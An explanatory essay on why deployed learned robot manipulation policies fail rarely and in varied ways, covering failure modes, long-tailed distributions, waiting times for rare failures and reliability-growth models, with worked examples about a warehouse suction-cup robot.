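# Rare and varied failures in deployed robot policies, and the limits of learning from them

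## Robot policies, their failures and the argument in brief

A robot policy is a program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Engineers long wrote these programs by hand, for machines that repeated the same motion in a controlled space. Many are now neural networks that researchers train on recordings of people doing the work, and companies run these learned policies in warehouses, factories and laundromats. Most of the work is manipulation, in which arms and grippers pick up, fold, pack and sort objects.

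An obvious way to improve a learned robot policy is to record its failures during deployment and train on the recordings. There is an argument that this plan must run out of training data, because a policy good enough to deploy seldom fails, and its remaining failures may be of many different kinds.

### What a policy computes and how it learns

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 two-armed robots shared one policy. The policy receives three camera pictures (one from the head and one from each wrist), 16 numbers that describe the joints and grippers, and a short written instruction such as "Pack the phone." It returns a chunk of 30 successive commands for the same joints and grippers, enough for about one second of motion, and then computes another chunk from new pictures. An episode is one attempt at one task, from start to success, failure or stop. Packing a phone, its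 cable, its charger and its manual into a box takes two to three minutes.

The training material consists mostly of demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot while a computer records the camera images and the person's commands. In imitation learning, engineers adjust the network until its output at each recorded moment is close to what the person did. The fleet study used a method called flow matching for this. The computer mixes a demonstrated chunk of commands A with random noise ε to get (1 − α)A + αε, with α drawn at random between 0 and 1. The network receives this mixture and the camera images, and the training penalty is the squared difference between its output and ε − A, the direction from the action to the noise. After training, the network starts from pure noise and works backwards along that direction to an action that suits the scene. The penalty measures how closely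 the network matches the demonstration, not whether the phone ended up in the box.

The most capable of these policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. According to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Google introduced the type in July 2023 with RT-2, a language model that could also read images and that Google trained to output robot actions directly. When told to move a can of Coca-Cola to Taylor Swift, the robot carried it to her photograph. She appeared nowhere in its robot data, but the model had learned her face from the internet. Such knowledge let robots attempt more tasks but did not make them dependable. According to Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, VLAs are still sensitive to an object's shape and position, the lighting, the phrasing of the instruction, and irrelevant features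 of the background.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a warehouse robot lifts plastic bags out of a bin with a suction cup and sets them in a shipping box. In every demonstration, the cup was new and the bag hung straight. The cup is now worn and grips a bag slightly off centre, so the bag hangs at a tilt and the wrist camera's image differs slightly from anything in the training data. The next chunk of commands is therefore a little worse, the arm swings the bag, and the next image differs even more from the training data.

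A simple calculation shows how much this feedback can matter. Suppose a policy makes 150 decisions in an episode and has a one in a thousand chance of straying from the demonstrated path at each. If it always returned to the path by the next decision, the average episode would contain 0.15 bad decisions. If it never returned, every later decision would also be bad, and the average would rise to about 11. Doubling the length of the task would double the first average and nearly quadruple the second. Real policies fall between these two cases because they recover from some errors.

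How often policies recover depends largely on whether their training data included examples of recovery. *RESample* (2025), a method for adding such examples, attributes poor recovery to a lack of recordings of recovery from ordinary mishaps, such as a misaligned gripper, an unstable contact, or an object that shifts or slips. *FailPatch* (2026) likewise argues that training on successes alone gives a policy little guidance once an episode starts to go wrong. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes errors that stay hidden through several steps that look competent and appear only when the robot touches something.

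There is some evidence on the other side. Generalist's *GEN-1*, the company's April 2026 announcement of its newest model, describes a robot that knocked a washer askew in its grip, then set it down to grasp it again or used its other hand. The company says these recoveries were well outside the training data. These are its own observations, and it does not report how often the recoveries work.

### Event, mode, cause, consequence

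The worn suction cup loses its seal halfway between the bin and the box, and the bag drops. People use "the failure" to mean several different things in a case like this.

The drop itself is the failure event, which is an episode, or a moment in one, in which the robot does not meet the stated success criterion. It happens once, at a particular time. From here on, "failure" on its own means a failure event.

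The drop belongs to a failure mode, which is a class of failures that share a mechanism and that the same fix could remove. A bag that falls because the arm clipped the rim of the bin looks much the same on the floor, but it belongs to a different mode because a new cup would not have prevented the fall. How finely to divide the modes depends on the fixes being considered. Drops from worn cups and drops from dusty bags are separate modes if the fix is to replace the cup, but they are one mode if the fix is to test the seal before lifting and grip again when it is weak. Anyone who counts failure modes has therefore chosen how finely to divide them, whether or not they mention it.

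The cause is the worn rubber, though one could trace it further back to the maintenance schedule that let the rubber wear. The cause need not lie in the policy, but a better policy might still compensate for the worn rubber by lifting more slowly.

The consequence is whatever the drop leads to. If the bag lands back in the bin, the robot may pick it up again, losing four seconds. If the bag holds a bottle of cooking oil, the drop may stop the line for an hour. The event, mode and cause are the same in both cases. Kim and colleagues distinguish reliability from safety for a related reason. They count a reliability result as evidence of safety only where it bears on a hazard.

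All of this depends on the success criterion, as does the failure rate, which is the probability that an episode fails under stated operating conditions. The criteria in *Learning from Fleet Experience* were strict. In the flower-arranging task, a robot failed if it moved the vase by more than two centimetres or made no progress for more than eight seconds. Six people who steered the robots by hand under the same rules scored 16.7 percentage points lower than the final policies, on average over the five tasks. A customer who cared only whether the flowers ended up in the vase would have measured a different failure rate on the same robots.

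### From a dropped bag to training data

If the warehouse robot kept the same records as the fleet study, it would save three pictures, the 16 joint and gripper readings and the command it executed 30 times a second. At the end, an operator would mark the attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. The record would not include the vacuum under the cup, the state of the rubber or the moment the seal began to fail.

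In some systems, people supply more than that bit. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 robots made by the Chinese company AgiBot on eight tasks, including restocking shop shelves and brewing tea. An operator who judged that an episode needed correcting could take over, and the corrective commands, called an intervention, went into the same store as the robot's own.

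Training a policy to imitate a recording of a dropped bag would teach it to drop bags. *Learning from Fleet Experience* instead uses the failed episode as a search query. The computer takes up to three seconds of the recording, excluding the final third of a second, and searches the successful episodes for the stretches with the most similar images and joint positions. It typically keeps the ten closest. The policy then trains more often on those stretches, imitating only commands from successful episodes.

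Wang and colleagues count the failure against the actions that led to it. An episode earns a reward of 1 if it ends in success and 0 otherwise. A second network, the critic, learns from these rewards to estimate how promising an action is in a given situation, and training shifts the policy towards actions that the critic rates higher. *F4R* (2026) describes a less direct method, in which the system rebuilds the failed scene in simulation, trains the policy there and returns the trained policy to the robot.

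### How reliable deployed manipulation is in 2026

The highest success rates come from selected tasks. Generalist claims an average of 99% on jobs such as folding boxes and packing phones, including one run of more than 1,800 blocks packed without intervention. It concedes that other tasks it tried do not reach that level, and that some jobs would need more than 99%. The policies in *Learning from Fleet Experience* succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of episodes, depending on the task. Each task had 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data, so the top rate means one failure. These results are the best documented, with written criteria and trial counts, but the robots learned at a single collection site and did set tasks there, not work for customers.

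Wang and colleagues report an average of 95%, but the measure differs by task. It is a plain success rate for the shop-shelf tasks and an average over steps for the four long tasks, with half credit for a step that needed a second try. The score for the long tasks therefore does not give the share of episodes that ended well.

There are also figures from working sites, nearly all of them companies' own claims. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, with a 96% success rate on a Mercedes-Benz production line, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Fakti.bg's *How Google’s Humanoid Robots Started Working at the Mercedes Factory* describes the job as taking car parts from shared containers and arranging them in a fixed order. The same model's success rate was 75% at taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a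 table, and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush.

Physical Intelligence (2026), which supplies policies to other robot companies, published an account by one of them, Ultra, of packing real customer orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. Autonomy is a different measure from success rate. Weave, a laundry company and the other partner on the same page, measures autonomy as a percentage of total time. By that measure, a robot that runs unaided for 96% of a shift might still need help with far more than 4% of its orders if each rescue is quick. Nomagic, which makes warehouse robots, told Fortune (2026) that a VLA aimed at its most common awkward cases had roughly halved the interventions those cases required.

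Success rates are lower where the surroundings vary more. AgiBot put a robot to work in a Shanghai convenience store, packing cooked food and fetching and restocking goods. *从“惊艳演示”到“持续作业* (张, 2026) reports the company's claim that the robot completed 28.6% of task runs on the first day and a steady 85.7% after the fifth. The report doesn't give the number of trials, but these percentages match two and six successes out of seven. The humanoid maker Figure claims that its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never seen, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

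At an industry panel convened by the Chinese business site 虎嗅, participants estimated that factory customers require performance of 99% or more and that mainstream VLAs reach around 60% unaided (虎嗅, *具身智能进入商业化硬核阶段*, 2026). The participants' working solution was to give the simple cases to conventional automation and the last 10 to 15% to people.

### The argument

The argument has five premises. The bag and the worn cup can illustrate each of them.

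1. **Deployable policies fail rarely.** A robot that dropped every fifth bag would not keep its job. Say that this one drops one in a thousand.
2. **The remaining failures are spread over many rare modes.** This is the "long tail" of the robotics literature. If worn cups account for one drop in fifty, the warehouse collects one example of that mode for every 50,000 bags it lifts.
3. **Records of these failures are often poor teaching material.** The video shows a bag falling. It does not show the rubber, or what the arm should have done instead.
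4. **The records cover a narrow range of situations.** Coverage is the share of the situations a policy will meet that its training data represents. The one recorded drop involved one kind of bag, at one height, under the lamps of one building.
5. **Making more failures on hardware is costly and dangerous.** Engineers could fit worn cups on purpose and film the result, which would make these induced failures. They would pay for robot time, staff and burst bags, and some failures are not ones that anybody should stage near people.

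The conclusion is that deployment failures alone cannot supply the data needed to remove the failures that remain.

The word "alone" is an important limit on the conclusion. Failure records can still be useful, and training on them can remove some failures. Failures produced in simulation may also help, as may methods that make a policy more reliable without any record of failure.

Researchers who accept several of the premises draw opposite conclusions from them. *F4R* observes that deployed robots fail in long-tailed situations that the training data barely contains. It calls capturing such cases exhaustively on real machines impractical, and uses simulation instead. Wang and colleagues also begin with rare failures that no fixed set of demonstrations can cover, but they conclude that robots should learn from deployment. A single robot encounters only a small fraction of possible situations,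 but they expect a fleet to encounter enough of them.

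## Why the remaining failures are rare and of many kinds

A policy that rarely fails may still fail in only a few ways. If worn suction cups had caused every drop by the warehouse robot, replacing the cups would fix the problem, however rare the drops were. The argument against relying on deployment failures therefore depends on its second premise, that the remaining failures come from many rare modes.

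### A long tail in numbers

Rank the failure modes of a policy from the most frequent to the least, and let pᵢ be the probability that an episode fails through mode i under stated operating conditions. If each failed episode counts towards exactly one mode, the rates add up to the failure rate p:

p = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …, where p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ ≥ …

A failure mode is rare if its rate is below a chosen threshold r. The tail share is the sum of the rare modes' rates divided by p. A distribution of failure modes is long-tailed when r is small but the tail share is substantial. Anyone who uses the term has to choose r and decide what counts as substantial. One sensible r is the rate below which a fleet would collect too few examples of a mode to learn from.

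Suppose the robot that drops one bag in a thousand has 25 modes as common as the worn cup, each with a rate of 2 in 100,000, and 500 others, each with a rate of one in a million. Each group accounts for half of the failure rate, so with r at one in 100,000, the tail share is 50%. If engineers removed all 25 common modes, the robot would still drop about 500 of the next million bags, and those drops would be of more than 300 different kinds.

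Another robot might also drop one bag in a thousand but have only two failure modes, each causing one drop in 2,000 bags. Its tail share is zero, and two fixes would eliminate the drops.

### Rare, severe, unfamiliar and heavy-tailed

People often use "long-tailed" loosely to mean rare, severe, or unlike anything in the training data. The robot with two modes shows that rare failures need not form a long tail. Frequent failures can also have many causes. *OK-Robot* (2024) describes a system that picked up and moved objects in ten homes it had never seen. It failed in 41.5% of attempts, and the researchers report a long tail of causes.

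A robot that breaks one wine glass in ten has a severe failure mode that is not rare at all.

A situation is out-of-distribution when it comes from conditions that the training data does not represent. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a self-driving car that has learned only from sunny days and then meets rain. Rain is out-of-distribution for that car, though it is not rare. Spilled oil on a dry road is rare, but it occurs in the same dry conditions that the training data represents, and the data lacks it only because nobody collected data from enough dry days.

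A robot arm can also face unfamiliar conditions constantly. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting arrangements. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the same policy failed in all eight attempts from those arrangements. The researchers suspected that the surroundings no longer matched the training data. If so, one out-of-distribution condition caused all eight failures, whereas a long tail consists of rare failures with many different causes.

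"Heavy-tailed" has a strict mathematical meaning, although Koopman, like many authors, uses it as a synonym for "long-tailed". A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential. For someone who has to fix a robot, the shape of the curve matters less than the tail share. If each failure mode is 0.5% less frequent than the one ranked just above it, the decline is exponential, so the distribution is not heavy-tailed, but the 25 most common modes cause only 12% of the failures. If the rate instead falls with the fourth power of the rank, the second mode is 16 times rarer than the first and the third is 81 times rarer. That distribution is heavy-tailed, yet its first two modes cause 98% of the failures.

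### When the rarest failure costs the most

The tail share counts all failures equally, regardless of how much loss each one causes. To account for loss, we can compare modes by pᵢcᵢ, where pᵢ is the mode's rate and cᵢ is its average loss per failure.

Suppose that nine bags in 10,000 slip off the suction cup and fall back into the bin, and that the robot needs four seconds to pick each one up again. These slips waste an average of 0.0036 seconds per lift. Suppose also that once in 100,000 lifts the suction pulls the cap off a bottle of cooking oil, which stops the line for an hour. This failure is 90 times rarer than a slip, but it wastes an average of 0.036 seconds per lift, ten times as much.

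Robots in a working warehouse show a similar contrast. *Stow* (2025) describes Amazon robots that place items in portable fabric shelves. One machine pulls aside the elastic bands across the front of a compartment while an arm pushes the existing contents over with a metal blade and inserts the new item. Human observers labelled 100,000 attempts. In 9.31% of them, the item stayed in the gripper and the robot could try again. An item fell to the floor in 3.77%, and the robot damaged something in 0.24%.

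Damage was the rarest of these outcomes, but the engineers describe it as so costly that the system is commercially viable only if damage stays very rare. Based on the paper's cycle times, the 9,311 harmless failures took about 19 seconds each, or roughly 49 hours of robot time in all. The 244 cases of damage would outweigh them if each were equivalent to losing more than about 12 minutes of robot time.

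A long tail of rare failures could therefore matter to a business even if it made up only a small share of all failures. But a warehouse could also tolerate hundreds of rare failure modes if each caused a delay of only four seconds.

### Where many modes could come from

Ordinary conditions can combine in many ways. If the object, its pose, its surface friction, the lighting and the wear on the gripper can each take ten values, there are only 50 individual values, but 1,000 pairs and 10,000 triples. A training set could include every value and still miss most of the triples.

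Koopman gives the example of a self-driving car that already recognises pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, the car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. The two situations call for different behaviour, so a fix for one might not help with the other.

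Not every combination is a separate mode, though. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, ran 20,000 simulated pick-and-place episodes with a Franka arm, a common research robot, and varied eight conditions. Kim then fitted an equation for the probability of success P:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = −1.469 + 3.691μ − 0.419m − 1.400μm

Here μ is the friction coefficient and m is the object's mass in kilograms. Because of the last term, extra friction helps less when the object is heavy. When μ is 0.6, the equation gives a 65% chance of success with a 100-gram object and 37% with a one-kilogram object.

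Friction and mass clearly act together, but combinations of conditions lengthen the tail only where they make the task fail in different ways. The equation describes a smooth slope, and the same change to the grip might help everywhere along it. Thousands of combinations of friction and mass would then belong to one mode. Kim did find that the typical failure changes with friction: at low friction, the gripper slipped repeatedly until time ran out, whereas at high friction, collisions were more common. These failures need different fixes, so the combinations produced more than one mode, but far fewer than thousands.

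Rare modes can also come to cause a larger share of failures because developers fix the common ones. Suppose the bag robot, when new, had four further modes that each caused a failure on one bag in 100. It would have failed on 4.1% of bags, and its 500 rarest modes would have caused 1.2% of the failures. Once engineers removed the four frequent modes, the failure rate would fall to 0.1%, and the same 500 modes would cause half of the remaining failures.

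Engineers tend to work on frequent problems first. In *Stow*, bands that had not opened fully caused 19% of the dropped items, more than any other cause, and the team is developing a model to abandon such attempts. The robot company Nomagic likewise aimed its new policy at its most common awkward cases. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) reports 53 failures that remained in a simulated household robot after its developers had improved the whole system. Of these, 47 came from manipulation, five from navigation and one from planning, which the paper describes as a shift in the bottleneck.

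This selection explains why the surviving failures are rare, but not why there are many kinds of them. It only raises the share of failures that come from rare modes that already existed. If the bag robot had started with five failure modes and engineers had removed four, it would have one left, however rare.

Long tasks give a robot more chances to fail. If each of n steps fails with probability q, independently of the others, the whole task fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. *A Mobile Manipulation System for One-Shot Teaching of Complex Tasks in Homes* (2019) reports tasks of about 45 steps, each with a 0.4% chance of a failure from which the robot could not recover. The formula predicts success in 83% of attempts, close to the observed 51 out of 60. The length of the tasks made failure more likely, but all nine failures came from just two modes. In one, the robot misjudged the position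 of an object or handle, so that, for example, the gripper slipped off.

Failures in other long tasks also concentrate in one stage. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested policies that used two robot arms to flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. One policy flipped the pancake in all 23 attempts but then picked it up in only five. In a folding task, *χ₀* (2026) found that most failures occurred while the robot was flattening the cloth.

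The largest test of this kind is simulated. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, control of simulated robots. The researchers divided 427 tasks into stages, and other language models labelled the stage at which each failed attempt went wrong. Attempts at a given task tended to fail at the same stage, usually the first. But the best agent solved only 34% of the tests under realistic conditions, and later stages may produce other failures that early ones hide. For example, an agent that cannot open the fridge never reaches the stage where it might drop the tomato.

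A single stage can also fail in several modes. A robot can fail to lift a pancake because the spatula is at the wrong angle or because the pancake has stuck to the pan. Long tasks can add modes that short ones lack. *MobiAgent* (2026) lists failures at the handoff between skills, where one skill ends in a pose from which the next cannot properly begin. With ten skills, there are 90 possible handoffs from one skill to a different one. Failures at these handoffs form one mode if a single correction to the starting pose fixes them all, and up to 90 if each handoff needs its own correction.

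Of these mechanisms, combinations give the best reason to expect many kinds of failure. Selection and long tasks mostly affect how often failures occur and which ones remain.

### What the published counts show

Most published studies of manipulation sort failures into a handful of classes. Kim's simulated Franka arm ran out of time in 38.1% of its failures, lost its grip in 26.6%, collided with something in 20.4% and missed the grasp in 14.9%. This distribution appears to be the opposite of a long tail, since even the smallest class accounts for about a seventh of the failures.

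Four was also the most the study could have found, because the program recorded every failed episode under one of these four endings. The percentages also depend on the choice of test conditions. They match the pooled failures from two rounds of tests, and in the second round Kim concentrated on conditions near the border between success and failure. A real warehouse would present a different mix of conditions. The Franka arm followed a hand-written program, not a learned policy, and succeeded in only a third of the episodes in the first round.

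Kim's three arms with suction grippers had only one class of failure, the missed grasp. In this simulation, a suction gripper forms a rigid joint with whatever it touches, so it cannot drop anything the way the worn cup in the warehouse drops bags. The missed grasps still had different causes. The shortest arm succeeded in only 9.6% of episodes, mainly because the objects lay at the edge of its reach. A longer arm succeeded in 74.3% and had most trouble with heavy objects. A new mounting position might fix the short arm's problem, but it would not help with heavy objects.

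Studies on physical robots have the same difficulty. *UniManip* (2026) reports tests in which 40% of trials failed. Failed grasps accounted for 16% of all trials and placement errors for 4%. *CuriousBot* (2025) divides failures into perception, decision and action. Its action failures include a gripper that opens too early, a loose grasp, and an unexpected collision between the robot and the object.

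*OK-Robot* is the clearest example of how varied failures can be within the broad categories of navigation, picking up and putting down. Picking up failed because of transparent objects that the depth camera misread, flat books that a two-fingered gripper could not lift off a table, counters too high for a grasp from above, and cameras that had drifted out of calibration. In navigation, the system could not find a "grey eye glass box" but succeeded when someone asked for a "grey eyeglass box".

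Still, three causes dominated: retrieving the wrong object from the robot's map (9.3%), choosing a difficult grasp (8.0%) and hardware trouble (7.5%). These percentages are probably shares of all attempts, because navigation errors of all kinds caused only 4% to 15% of attempts to fail, depending on how tidy the room was. If so, the three causes account for at least about three-fifths of the failures. The other failures may well form a tail of rarer causes, but the system failed far too often to deploy.

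### How labels hide or create a tail

Broad labels hide rare kinds of failure by grouping failures that need different fixes. In *Stow*, the label for harmless failed attempts covers items too heavy to push aside, soft items that wrap themselves around the blade, and a crinkled plastic pack that jammed the items next to it. Another class, "other", holds 819 of the 14,141 unsuccessful attempts. The engineers describe it as a subjective catch-all for many kinds of event. If the robots have a long tail of rare failures, some of those failures are probably in this class.

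Labels can also split one failure mode in two. *Stow* reports that dropped items and harmless failures often had the same root causes. The difference was whether the robot detected the problem before it let go of the item.

Labels that are too fine can make failures with a single cause look like many rare kinds of failure. Suppose all of a robot's drops come from worn suction cups, and the warehouse handles 500 products in equal numbers. An analyst who made a separate class for each product would report 500 rare failure modes, each with a rate of 2 in a million, even though replacing the cups would eliminate all of them.

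Even when sorting is automatic, someone must choose how to group the failures. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) describes a method that uses one language model to explain each failure and another to group the explanations. The method was tested on 100 simulated kitchen failures for which experts had defined eight modes. A standard topic-modelling program sorted the same explanations into groups of 41, 38 and 12, with vague names such as "Robot task failures".

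Gupta and colleagues' method also sets aside failures that fit no group. These probably include examples of rare modes, but a failure can also be set aside for other reasons, such as a bad explanation. The explanations agreed with the experts' in 76% of simulated cases and 57% of real ones, as judged by a language model.

A better check, based on the definition of a failure mode, would be to fix one failure, then recreate others with the same label and see which ones the fix prevents. Failures that still occur belong to a different mode. This would be slow, and none of these taxonomies is based on such a test.

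### The missing fleet data

A ranked list of failure modes with counts would settle much of the question, but nobody appears to have published one for a deployed fleet of robots running learned manipulation policies. *Stow* comes closest, with 100,000 labelled attempts in a working warehouse, but it classifies them by outcome rather than by what caused each failure. Its robots also combine learned vision with conventional motion planning, so their failures may differ from those of a policy that turns images directly into commands.

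A useful list of failures would need many entries and fine-grained labels. If the bag robot with 525 failure modes recorded 100 drops, they would include about 69 different modes on average, 52 of which would appear only once. That would be strong evidence of a long tail of rare modes. With broad labels, the same 100 drops could fall into only four classes, which would hide the tail.

Such a log is hard to collect from policies good enough to deploy, because they rarely fail. In the fleet study with the phone-packing robots, the least reliable task had eight failures in 120 trials. Larger collections come mostly from weaker policies. In *Rollout then Recycle*, Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026) released 3,118 episodes of seven policies attempting 12 tabletop tasks, and 73% of the episodes were failures. An operator marked each episode as successful, suboptimal or failed, but did not record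 the kind of failure. Someone could sort the roughly 2,300 failures by cause, but the result would describe policies that fail most of the time.

*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of the field, describes manipulation failures as highly varied and says that failure data is not systematically organised. Both points fit the evidence. Manipulation failures have many causes, but it is still unknown whether rare failure modes make up a large share of a good policy's failures.

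### What carries over from driving

The case for a long tail is more developed for self-driving cars. Koopman, who has worked on their safety for about 30 years, argues that cars encounter huge numbers of situations that are each too rare to appear in training data but together too common to ignore. He compares collecting driving data to studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets, which would probably not include a grand prize winner because the odds are about one in 292 million.

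Koopman thinks the supply of such edge cases is, for practical purposes, infinite. He says training on an edge case does not always fix it, and speculates that this is a weakness of systems that learn to drive end to end. In his view, the industry has already conceded the point by employing remote assistants, people who help a car from a distance when it cannot handle a situation.

Part of this is true by definition. Koopman defines an edge case as anything the training data under-represents, and he takes any mistake without an equipment defect to mean that the car has met one. Every such mistake would then count as an edge case, whether the car had ten failure modes or ten million. His examples make a large number plausible, but he gives no count.

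Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, did measure a tail, although not one of failure modes. They trained a network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, along with the expected spread of the error. They then divided each actual error by that spread. The fraction of errors larger than s followed the formula

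δ(s) = (1 + s/a)^(1/k)

where a is a positive scale and k is a negative number that sets how heavy the tail is. Across data from human drivers and automated vehicles in the United States, Europe and China, the fits had an average R² of about 0.97, where 1 would be perfect.

For the Waymo vehicles, a was 4.111 and k was −0.230. With these values, the formula puts 3.1% of errors beyond five times the predicted spread, whereas a standard normal curve puts about six in ten million there. Part of this gap arises because the network predicted too narrow a spread. A normal curve as wide overall as the fitted one would put 1.6% of errors beyond that same point. The shape of the tail matters much more at ten times the predicted spread, where the fitted formula gives 0.5% and the wider normal curve gives about one in 700,000.

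The tail of the error distribution affected the crash rate when Chen and colleagues simulated traffic. Human-driven vehicles with normally distributed errors had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. With the fitted formula, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, which was not significantly different statistically from the rate of about two on real roads. However, the heaviness of the tail varied a good deal between datasets. Two of the fits had k close to zero (−0.015 and −0.041), where the formula is nearly exponential.

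Even a perfect fit would not show that cars have many failure modes, because the formula describes the size of a deviation, not its cause. A car that always braked for the same wrong reason, usually gently and occasionally very hard, could have a heavy tail of acceleration errors but only one failure mode. Similarly, a study could fit the same formula to an arm's position or grip force without showing how many fixes the arm needed.

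Koopman's reasoning about combinations applies better to robot arms, because they also encounter familiar things in unfamiliar arrangements. An arm's job is harder than a car's in one respect. It has to make contact with objects, which a car mostly has to avoid, and the outcome can depend on friction, weight and stiffness that camera images don't show.

A warehouse, however, has much more control over its robots' surroundings than a car company has over a city. It can fix the lighting, exclude awkward products and change the gripper. *Stow* attributes its robots' low damage rate largely to a tool that keeps the new item from touching those already on the shelf. Many of the robots' failures also left the item safely in the gripper for another try, whereas a car cannot retry after a collision. The comparison with driving is therefore weakest for a robot that arranges known parts on a production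 line. It is much stronger for a household robot, which has to work with whatever objects, lighting and clutter each home contains.

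## How fast failures arrive and how far fixing them lowers the failure rate

A company that wants to learn from its robots' failures has to wait for them to happen, and the failure rate determines how long. The benefit of fixing those failures depends on how many failure modes make up that rate.

### Waiting for failures

If an episode fails with probability p, a robot needs k/p episodes on average to fail k times. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time takes about 10,000 episodes to fail 100 times, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time takes about 100,000. A robot that runs nonstop and finishes an episode every minute would need 69 days to complete 100,000 episodes. At two and a half minutes per episode, which is typical of the phone-packing task, it would need almost six months.

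The wait for a particular mode is longer. At one bag a minute, the warehouse robot would encounter a mode with a rate of one in a million about once every two years on average. The chance that a mode with rate p has not appeared after t episodes is (1 − p)ᵗ, or approximately e^(−pt) when p is small. After twice the average wait, there is a 14% chance that the robot has recorded no example of the mode.

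The same formula shows how high the failure rate could still be after a run without failures. If a robot completes n episodes without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give such a run a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is about 3/n when p is small, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 episodes without a failure, the true rate could still be 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 such episodes.

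The most reliable task in the fleet study failed once in 120 trials, which is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 4%. Generalist's run of more than 1,800 blocks without intervention would put the intervention rate below about 0.17% per block, but only if the company fixed the test's length in advance. A run chosen afterwards because it went well is weaker evidence.

Checking a repair takes even longer than finding the problem. Worn cups cause one drop in 50,000 bags. After fitting a better cup, the warehouse would have to lift about 150,000 bags without such a drop to be 95% confident that the new cup had made any difference.

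### The curse of rarity

Even when the training data includes failures, the rest of the data can outweigh them. Liu and Feng (2022) describe this problem mathematically in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, and nothing in their mathematics is specific to driving.

A neural network is trained in many small steps. For each training example, the computer calculates a gradient, the direction to change the network's parameters to improve its performance on that example. It then averages the gradients over many examples and moves the parameters slightly in the average direction. Liu and Feng divide the examples into critical events, which make up a fraction ρ of the total, and normal events. They assume that the gradients from normal events average to zero, so normal events add noise to the average without shifting it in any particular direction.

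Let X be the gradient from one example, and let B be 1 if the example is critical and 0 if it is normal. The computer could average X over all the examples, or it could average XB, which replaces the gradient of every normal example with zero. Both averages have the same expected value, μ. If X² is on average the same size in critical and normal events, then

Var(XB) = ρE[X²] − μ² ≤ ρ(E[X²] − μ²) = ρVar(X)

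The variance of the ordinary average is therefore at least 1/ρ times as large as it would be with the normal examples zeroed out. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large.

Suppose a network has a single parameter. Each normal episode gives a gradient of +1 or −1 with equal probability, each critical episode gives +1, and one episode in a thousand is critical. The true average gradient is then about 0.001. Estimating it with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 million episodes if all of them are averaged. Ignoring the normal episodes removes their noise and reduces the number to about 100,000, but the robots still have to run that many episodes to record 100 critical ones.

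Normal data probably teaches a policy something on average, at least in imitation learning. Ordinary demonstrations show a robot how to grasp, lift and place, and their gradients average to zero only once the policy has learned what it can from them. A firmer grasp learned from ordinary bags may also prevent some of the rare drops.

The assumption about the size of X² has a different weakness, which is that Liu and Feng defend it mainly for the start of training, when the network's parameters are random. A deployed policy has already been trained, and it probably has small gradients on episodes that it handles well. If the normal gradients in the example shrank to ±0.01 while the critical ones stayed at +1, ignoring the normal episodes would reduce the variance by only 9%, not 99.9%. So the noise could be a minor problem for a good policy, although failures would arrive just as slowly.

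Liu and Feng also advise counting both crashes and near misses, in which the car avoided a crash, as critical, because a network needs examples of both penalties and rewards. For the warehouse robot, near misses would be the bags that swung and tilted but stayed on the cup. These are presumably more common than drops, so including them would provide more data from the same number of lifts.

### Fixing one mode at a time

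Waiting for failures and removing their causes is an old engineering practice. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes the US defence department's traditional version, "test, analyze, and fix", in which engineers trace each failure to its root cause, change the design and test again.

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) worked out how far fixing faults can reduce the failure rate of software. Their model also works for robots if failure modes replace software faults and episodes replace running time. It assumes that operating conditions stay the same, that engineers remove each mode as soon as it causes one failure, and that removing one mode leaves the others unchanged.

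A mode with rate pᵢ survives t episodes with probability e^(−pᵢt), because it survives only if it has never appeared. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after t episodes is therefore pᵢe^(−pᵢt). Adding up all N modes gives the expected failure rate:

p(t) = p₁e^(−p₁t) + p₂e^(−p₂t) + … + p_N e^(−p_N t)

A very frequent mode contributes almost nothing to this sum because engineers will already have found it. A very rare mode will probably still be there, but it seldom causes a failure. The largest contribution comes from a mode whose rate is exactly 1/t, and it equals 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. With N modes, then,

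p(t) ≤ N/(et)

This bound holds whatever the individual failure rates are, so you can calculate the worst case from an estimate of the number of failure modes, without observing any failures.

The table compares three robots. The first has ten equally common failure modes, the second has 1,000 equally common modes, and both start with a failure rate of 1%. The third has 1,000 modes with rates from one in 10,000 down to one in a billion, each about 1.1% rarer than the one ranked above it. Its total failure rate starts slightly under 1%.

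| Episodes | 10 equal modes | 1,000 equal modes | 1,000 unequal modes | Bound for 1,000 modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0.87% | none |
| 10,000 | 0.00005% | 0.90% | 0.55% | 3.7% |
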